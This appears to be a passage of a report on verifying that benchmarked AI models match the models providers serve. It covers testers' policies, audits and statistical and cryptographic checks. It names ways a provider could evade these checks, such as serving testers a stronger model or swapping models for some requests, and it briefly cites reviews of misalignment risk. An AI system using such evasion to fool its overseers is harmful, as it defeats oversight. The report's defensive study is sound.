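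Testing before release makes the most sense for dangerous abilities, since finding one afterwards may be too late. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let federal officials examine new models for national security risks before release. The public learns little from such tests. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that in August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that nobody outside the process knows who the evaluators are or whether their assumptions are sound. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company kept training a model after officials tested it.

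### ARC Prize Verified

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tested o3 and GPT-6 Astra, publishes unusually detailed rules for its testing. It set up the ARC Prize Verified programme because companies were announcing ARC-AGI scores they had measured in different ways. According to the foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified*, a score counts as verified only if it was measured through the official process on the hidden test set.

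Under its *Official Testing Policy*, the ARC Prize Foundation tests leading models on a "semi-private" set of tasks. Because the tasks have to pass through the provider's servers, ARC Prize requires the provider to agree not to retain them. It accepts that some may leak anyway, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year and watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of exposure. It shares a second hidden set, used for its prize competition, with only a few trusted parties.

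ARC Prize mostly tests public models. To qualify for testing, a commercial provider's interface must bring in more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company earning that much needs its models to be good at more than puzzles. Smaller developers can use a community leaderboard, but ARC Prize doesn't verify most of the scores there.

For each model, ARC Prize publishes a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits. Tools are off unless otherwise stated in the file. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, it also publishes the model's answers, costs and score on every task, and on ARC-AGI-3 it publishes replays of the games. It labels the harness behind each ARC-AGI-3 score, so readers can see why Astra has two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. If it leaves out a reasoning level, it promises to explain why.

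ARC Prize caps the cost of each semi-private run at $10,000, but every total it published for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 was above $17,000. Its testing policy contains no exception that would explain the difference.

ARC Prize Foundation publishes the score of an unreleased model no later than 30 days after the model's release. If the model is already public, the deadline is 30 days after the test. Sponsors can't extend either deadline, so a developer could keep a bad score private indefinitely only by never releasing the model. ARC Prize tells developers not to use its tests as a development tool, which should discourage them from submitting many variants of a model, but it doesn't limit how many they can submit.

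The rules also do not require ARC Prize to retest a model after release, or to check that the released version matches the one it tested. ARC Prize did both for o3 on its own initiative.

ARC Prize takes donations and free computing from companies whose models it tests, and discloses these contributions. Five AI companies had contributed when it announced the Verified programme. Sponsors get no access to the hidden tasks and no say in what ARC Prize tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members with a stake in a company, or a job offer from one, must stay out of decisions about that company's models. Three academics review the methods, but not each result. If a company targets the hidden tasks or otherwise manipulates its results, ARC Prize can remove the scores, announce the removal and ban the company permanently. Submitting a special model under a product's name would presumably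 count as manipulation, but the policy doesn't mention it.

Model identity is much less in doubt when ARC Prize verifies an open-source entry from its community leaderboard. The entrant must publish the full solution, which ARC Prize then runs on the hidden tasks using its own accounts. It accepts the new score only if it is within 10 percentage points of the public score on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone can download the system that earned the score, although a solution that calls a commercial model may behave differently if that model changes. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to publish a model's weights to have it tested this way.

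### Whether other testers check again after release

Arena, formerly LMArena, has the strongest rule on this point. A developer that wants an early score must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. After the Maverick affair, Arena said it was changing its policies to support "fair, reproducible evaluations" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It now also requires the developer to keep the model available for at least 30 days. The earlier rules promised voters only two weeks with a newly listed model (LMSYS, 2024).

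| Tester | What it tests | Checks after release |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Mostly public models, some before release | No stated duty; retested o3 by choice |
| Arena | Public models, and unreleased ones under anonymous labels | Collects fresh votes; removes an early score if the models differ |
| Artificial Analysis | Nine benchmarks, combined into an index | No schedule in its overview of the index |
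| Epoch AI | FrontierMath and other benchmarks | No rule in its account of FrontierMath; tested the released o3 by choice |

New votes on Arena are a kind of retest, because voters judge whatever version the provider is serving at the time. But if Arena pools new votes with old ones, the rating is slow to reflect a change in the model. If a model with 10,000 votes suddenly became 50 points worse, the next 1,000 votes would lower its pooled rating by less than five points.

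A tested model can also have the same weights as the released model and still differ from the product. Under its rules dated 30 April 2026, Arena let a provider choose the system prompt for testing a public model. A customer who uses the model through the API might never see that prompt. A later version of the rules omits the sentence that allowed this, but it doesn't require the test to use the product's own prompt.

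Artificial Analysis repeats some of its tests three or five times, but these repeats can't detect a model update made the following month. Its private tests, which make up 60% of the index, protect against contamination rather than against model updates.

Two days after OpenAI released o3, Epoch AI published a FrontierMath score for the released model that was much lower than the one OpenAI had reported. Customers who had relied on OpenAI's figure could then reconsider almost immediately. But a tester that retests voluntarily may not have the time or money to test the next model, and readers then can't tell whether an old score still holds.

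### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

FrontierMath was less independent than it first appeared. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It also had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50, whose solutions it would not get. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

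Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded its math benchmark on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3's record score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI had agreed not to reveal the funding before then, and that it made the disclosure in a footnote to the fifth update of its paper. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell them.

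OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

o3's scores are some evidence that OpenAI kept its promise. A model that had memorised the solutions to most of the problems should have scored far above 25.2%. This doesn't rule out subtler uses, such as checking several training methods against the problems and keeping the one that worked best.

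A holdout set can reveal both kinds of advantage, because a model that benefited from the other problems should do worse on the new ones. With only 50 problems, though, the test isn't very sensitive. For example, if a model scored 25% on the other 250 problems and 15% on the holdout, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. OpenAI would also have the holdout questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them, so a set that the developer never sees would be safer.

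### Paying for tests and getting early access

Testing is expensive, which makes free credits from developers attractive. At retail prices, ARC Prize's published runs of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 would cost about $359,000 in total, a large sum for a small nonprofit. A developer can also give a tester access to a new model a few weeks early, so that the tester's results appear on launch day, when readers are paying attention. A tester who publishes a result that embarrasses the developer might worry about losing both the credits and the early access.

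Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access to private information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can influence when the test happens, what it covers and what the tester publishes. Disclosing donations, as ARC Prize does, lets readers allow for one source of pressure on the tester. It would also help to disclose who chose the tested version and whether the developer could block the result.

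### Terms that restrict benchmarking

A tester who avoids such contracts still has to accept the provider's ordinary terms of use. Abraham and Bucknall found terms that restrict benchmarking, or could plausibly do so, at six of the nine developers they examined. Cohere explicitly bans using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products, which they could try to apply to a benchmark. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, also prohibits benchmarking.

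Cohere's ban is awkward because its researchers led the criticism of LMArena. Cohere also earned the highest percentage of the points available to it on Abraham and Bucknall's Scorecard, so a company can disclose a lot about its models and still reserve the right to stop outsiders from checking them.

In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a competing-products clause, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct rival, so this is weak evidence about how Anthropic would treat a university researcher. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis regularly publish scores for models from companies with such clauses. These clauses may deter people more if they don't have a lawyer or a well-known name, especially if they have found that a product performs worse than advertised.

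Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour under which regulators would protect people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice.

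The condition about commercial purposes could exclude Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, two companies whose tests have exposed large differences between configurations. A better rule might protect any tester that publishes its methods and results, whether or not it makes money. The notice period should also start after the test, since a provider that knows about a test in advance could prepare for it.

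### Serving the tester a better model

A dishonest provider could recognise a tester's account and send the tester's requests to a stronger model, or to the same model with more computation. Providers can already serve different systems to different customers. OpenAI's faulty experiment with the conversation record, for instance, affected only some Codex users. Meta's special version of Maverick appeared on LMArena under its own label, so it isn't an example of a provider secretly rerouting a tester's requests.

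Keeping tasks hidden can make it easier for a provider to identify the tester. ARC Prize protects its tasks by having each provider agree not to retain them, so the provider may be able to tell which account belongs to ARC Prize. If ARC Prize switched to an anonymous account, it would lose that protection and might have to replace the tasks much sooner.

A tester can avoid this trade-off by sending public or disposable questions through both kinds of account. Suppose someone gives Larch the same 500 questions through a well-known testing account and an ordinary customer's account. Larch scores 60% through the testing account and 52% through the customer's. It answers 70 questions correctly only through the testing account and 30 only through the customer's. If both accounts reached the same system, chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 10,000 tries.

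Such a result would show that the accounts got different systems, but not that the provider intended to cheat. The customer's account might have been part of an experiment, or had a lower default effort setting or a stricter safety filter. To check for these, the tester would need to match the settings and repeat the comparison with several ordinary accounts, ideally opened by different people. Neither ARC Prize nor Arena promises such checks in its rules. A provider could defeat them by recognising the benchmark's questions instead of the account, so the questions should be new and look like ordinary requests.

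### Proposals for auditing developers

Outside tests can't reveal how many variants a developer discarded or which results it withheld, but an auditor with access to the company's records could find out. Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of the leading AI companies, in which independent experts would use private information to check claims about safety and security. Ordinary benchmark scores aren't their main concern, but the same access would let an auditor examine those too.

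One proposal for auditing AI developers defines four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a minimum for all leading developers. The second gives auditors more private information and relies less on the company's statements, and the proposal calls for the most advanced companies to reach it soon. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company, so for now a developer that deliberately showed auditors one snapshot and sold another could escape detection.

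The proposal deals more directly with models that change after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions are no longer met. A new release would trigger another review, and automated checks would watch for changes in the API's behaviour and configuration. These measures come closest to checking that the evaluated and released models are the same, though they would mainly detect differences from whichever version the auditors first examined.

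Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The paper also proposes a separate body to oversee the auditors, which could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea.

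### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, has reviewed Anthropic's internal assessments of catastrophic risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not test whether its evaluations described the models customers were using. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but it thought the report fell well short of confidently ruling out misalignment.

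Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on Mythos 5 and Model 2. Anthropic used Model 2 only internally, so testing the public interface would have missed it. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July, so it doesn't apply to Claude Opus 5, which came out later.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to have relevant expertise, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

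The first results show that better access doesn't always give readers more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the supporting evidence.

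METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used the same access. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Auditors can evidently disagree somewhat with the company that grants them access. But these reviews concern catastrophic risks, and neither their stated scope nor their main findings include checking whether the evaluated models match the ones on sale.

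### The White House accord

Six companies have now promised to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the government's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
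2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. All of these commitments are voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

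None of the accord's four layers includes a check that the evaluated and released models are the same. A company could meet every deadline even if its auditor reviewed the controls on one snapshot and customers used another. The auditor might discover the difference while checking how the company monitors its live models.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Checking whether a published score came from the model now on sale is much simpler. An auditor could compare the hash of the tested weights, recorded in the evaluation log, with the hash of the weights on the live servers on an unannounced date. The auditor would also have to compare the system prompts, filters and routing, and repeat the check after updates.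 Companies could add these checks to their auditors' contracts before a science of catastrophic risk exists.

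## Technical checks that the served model is the tested model

An auditor inside a company can compare the weights it tested with the weights on its live servers. Outsiders have to test the model's answers or rely on evidence from the provider. The table lists four kinds of check, starting with the one that needs the least cooperation:

| Check | What the provider must do | What it can show | What can defeat it |
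|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Nothing special, if the tester has a reference copy | The service's answers differ from the reference's | Giving testers the right model, or swapping models for only some requests |
| Hash | Publish a fingerprint of the model's files | Two files are identical | Serving a different file, or changing something outside it |
| Secure processor | Run the model on special hardware | Which software and weights the hardware loaded | Flawed hardware, or parts of the product that run elsewhere |
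| Cryptographic proof | Prove individual answers mathematically | Particular weights produced an answer | Faulty proof software, or parts of the product outside the proof |

### Comparing answers with a reference

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even two identical copies will give different answers to the same prompt. A tester therefore has to compare many answers at once. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one set from a trusted reference, such as weights downloaded from the developer, and another from the service. They then measure the distance between the two sets with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

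MMD = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2 E[k(r, s)]

Here r and r′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, s and s′ are two of the service's answers to it, and E is an average over prompts and pairs of answers. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The MMD is therefore large when answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source. If both sources run the same model, the MMD is zero on average.

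A distance estimated from a few hundred answers will rarely be exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large it could get by chance. She pools the answers, randomly relabels them as "reference" or "service", and calculates the distance again. She repeats this a thousand times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the original.

In simulations with 25 prompts, 10 answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included rounding the weights and adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected every swap to an entirely different model, except within the Llama family, where it caught about three in four.

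Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would expect fewer than one false alarm across all 31 tests. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses his connection to the company, and the code is public, so others can repeat the tests.

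A service that fails the test isn't necessarily worse. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. A service that passes may still differ, because the test misses some changes. Failing to find a difference is also weaker evidence than showing that two services are equivalent within a margin.

### Ordinary variation and deliberate evasion

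Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on its chips, its software and how many other requests it is handling. Like the rounding in quantization, these tiny differences can change which word the model picks.

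This rules out the simplest test, which is to turn off the randomness and check whether the answers are identical. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* with 100 prompts and two open-weight models. The answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

A tester can allow for ordinary variation by first comparing two unmodified copies of the model on different machines. Gao and colleagues compared each service with both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the weights, and counted a service as different only if it failed both comparisons.

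Deliberate evasion is harder to detect, because a host might serve the right model for 80% of requests and a cheaper version for the rest. The MMD is a squared distance, so replacing a share *s* of the answers produces only *s*² of the MMD that replacing all of them would, or 4% for a 20% substitution. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of answers from an 8-bit version into those of a large Llama model, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag the correct model by mistake. On smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the 8-bit version.

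Other tests that use only text also did poorly. Trained classifiers could tell 8-bit versions from the originals only about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is sometimes revealed its family but not its size or precision, and a system prompt could make it give another company's name. Rerunning benchmarks wasn't a reliable way to identify the model behind a service either, because the scores were usually so close. For example, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

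### Checking an open-weight model at a host

Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, also releases the weights of a smaller model, Larch Mini, and reports that it scores 48% on a programming benchmark. A customer wants to buy access to Larch Mini from a cheap host, and wants to know whether the score applies to the version that host runs.

1. She downloads the weights, confirms that they are the snapshot the developer tested, and reruns the benchmark on a rented computer. She gets about 48%, which connects the score to the weights.
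2. She writes 25 new prompts based on her own work, so the host can't recognise them from a public test.
3. She collects 10 answers per prompt from her copy and 10 from the host, with the same system prompt, randomness setting and limit of 50 tokens.
4. Two answers from her copy match at 9.0 positions on average, two from the host match at 9.6, and one from each match at 8.8. The MMD is 9.0 + 9.6 − 2 × 8.8 = 1.0.
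5. She shuffles the labels 1,000 times. Only three shuffles give a distance of 1.0 or more, so the p-value is 0.003.

The host is almost certainly serving something different from her copy, but she doesn't yet know what. She rounds her copy's weights to 4 bits and repeats the test. This time the p-value is 0.40, which is consistent with the host using a 4-bit version, though some other change might produce similar answers.

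To learn whether the difference matters, she gives both versions the benchmark's questions and compares the gap between their scores with a margin she chose beforehand. If the gap is clearly within the margin, she can still use the published score as a guide. If not, she can pay more for another host, or ask this one what precision it runs the model at.

### Watching for changes cheaply

Repeating such a test often enough to catch later changes can be expensive. It also produces false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 a year on a model that never changed.

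In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) present a much cheaper method for services that report the model's probability for each possible next token. They send only the letter "x", ask for one token and record the probabilities. These vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages over several requests.

They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. It scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670. It could also detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the other test. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reported probabilities.

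The researchers also monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. To limit false alarms, they counted only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above a service's usual variation. They can't tell whether a provider changed the weights or only its servers. When they asked four providers about the changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's text output. The method looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. With the randomness turned off, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input, ordinary numerical variation makes it switch between the tied tokens. Even a tiny change to the weights can break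 the tie, after which the model gives only one of them.

Three new samples are enough for a quick check, but they are not very reliable for a single prompt. If two tokens are exactly tied, all three samples will match a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. With five independent prompts, this would happen on all five in only about one check in 1,000. The researchers used five prompts and scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The closest competing method that used only text cost $67 and scored 0.88.

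They found border inputs on 78% of the 131 services they searched. In a separate trial, they checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's changelog, where the company recorded redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

Both methods compare a service with its own past, so they can't detect that it served the wrong model from the start. They would be most useful to people who run benchmarks. A tester who collected border inputs on the day of a benchmark run could find out, for a few dollars a year, when the benchmark might need to be rerun.

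### Why a closed model needs a trusted reference

The customer in the Larch Mini example could run the weights herself, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-6 Astra, so an outsider has to get reference answers from a service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses this approach to test relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models. For each model, the researchers build a fingerprint from a reference service's answers and compare the relay's answers with it.

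Comparing a relay with the developer's own service can show that the relay is serving something else. It can't show that the developer's service is running the benchmarked snapshot, because that service is the reference. If Meta had offered Maverick only through an API, every relay could have matched that API even though the version on LMArena was a different, experimental one.

The developer therefore has to let somebody trustworthy sample the tested snapshot. A benchmark owner with access before release could collect 250 answers to secret prompts on the day of the test and repeat the prompts after release. Arena could use this method to enforce its rule that the released model must be the one that received the early score. It would need to keep the system prompt and settings the same, or it might mistake a new system prompt for new weights. The developer could still defeat this check by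 serving the tested snapshot whenever it recognised Arena's account.

Developers could also help by sharing the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. A tester could then compare individual answers from the service with those from a trusted copy of the model, which someone would have to run. With the same seed and weights, the two should make nearly all the same choices, so the tester would need to allow for only a few numerical differences. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this with tests that only compare overall patterns of answers.

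### Hashes and what they leave out

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, while changing even one of 400 billion weights gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. If a developer publishes the hash of the weights it tested, anyone who downloads the model can check that they have the same file.

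Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest link they found at any provider between a name and a fixed version. Someone who records the hash when running a benchmark can request the same version later.

They slightly overstate the case when they also say that the evaluator can verify that the two versions are identical. A remote customer never sees the files, so she has to trust Replicate to run the version that matches the hash. The system makes it hard to change a version by accident and easy to refer to an old one, but a dishonest host could display one hash and serve another model.

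A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the system prompt, safety filters or routing. All three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 would have left that hash the same. A provider could publish hashes of these other parts too, but they wouldn't show which model answered a given question. If the Larch app sends a random 20% of questions to a smaller model, the hashes of both models and the routing rule are the same whichever model answers, so the provider would also need a record for each answer.

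### Attestation by secure processors

Some processors can vouch for the software they run. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the main component, a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area that even the computer's operating system can't read. A check has three steps:

1. The processor loads the software and weights into the protected area and calculates a "measurement" of them, typically a chain of hashes.
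2. It signs a report containing the measurement, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one for the tested system.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to benchmarks. The developer loads its model into the protected area, and the auditor loads the test software and questions. The hardware runs the benchmark and signs the result, which goes into a public registry. Users can later check that they are dealing with the audited model. The developer and auditor can keep the weights and questions secret from each other. This could help ARC Prize, which currently has to send its hidden tasks through providers' servers. The paper's prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

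The slowdown from the protection seems modest. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced output by less than 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%. The slowdown might be different for a leading model spread over many chips.

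Customers have to trust the hardware manufacturer, and someone has to establish the correct measurement. If the provider keeps its software secret, a matching measurement shows only that the software hasn't changed since an auditor looked at it. Filters and routers can also run outside the protected area, where the provider could change them without affecting the measurement. Customers can use this check only if the provider chooses to offer it.

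### Proofs that particular weights produced an answer

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies a compact form of these proofs to benchmark scores. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer then runs the benchmark and proves that the committed weights produced the answers. Anyone can check the proofs and calculate the score.

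If the developer also proves its answers to customers against the same commitment, customers can confirm that the weights match those that produced the benchmark score. Until recently, this was impractical for large models. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that one toolkit, EZKL, ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine when the model's internal width reached 512. Large language models are many times wider. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B. The paper proposes a check that takes milliseconds but examines only selected paths through the network.

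In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a faster system, FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* described a competing one.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion |
| Cost compared with running the model | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
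| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes | About 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | No |

The 70–95 times figure comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Most of the other FlashProve figures come from Solberg, who has an interest in the comparison but also lists where FlashProve does better. Maverick appears to be the largest model anyone has handled this way. It uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, so the proof takes much less computation than the model's full size suggests.

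Sable and FlashProve both replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result. This removes ordinary numerical variation but creates a slightly different model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same token first as the original at only 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick, which starts from another party's 4-bit copy, differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The effect on benchmarks may be small, since Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A developer should still benchmark the whole-number version it serves, because benchmarking the original and then proving answers from the whole-number version would create a new mismatch.

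FlashProve's proofs don't cover random choices, and they still pass if a provider cuts a reply short. Sable would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits open models. Computers have checked the mathematics behind FlashProve's protocol, but its developers have only tested the software that implements it, so the software could still contain a bug. Neither system can show whether the developer trained on the benchmark or chose the best of 27 variants before making its commitment.

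Proving a benchmark score is already affordable for a medium-sized open model. Sable can prove 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. If each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, together with its answer, fit within that length, proving the whole score would take about five hours on one chip and cost about $13.

Proving every answer to customers would multiply a provider's computing costs, but random checks might be enough if the provider had to send each answer before knowing whether the customer would ask for a proof. Proving an answer costs 41 to 50 times as much as running the model, so proving one in a hundred would add 41% to 50% to the provider's computing costs. A provider that used a cheaper model for 20% of requests would have only about a 1% chance of passing 20 such checks, though Cai and colleagues' statistical test barely detected the same substitution.
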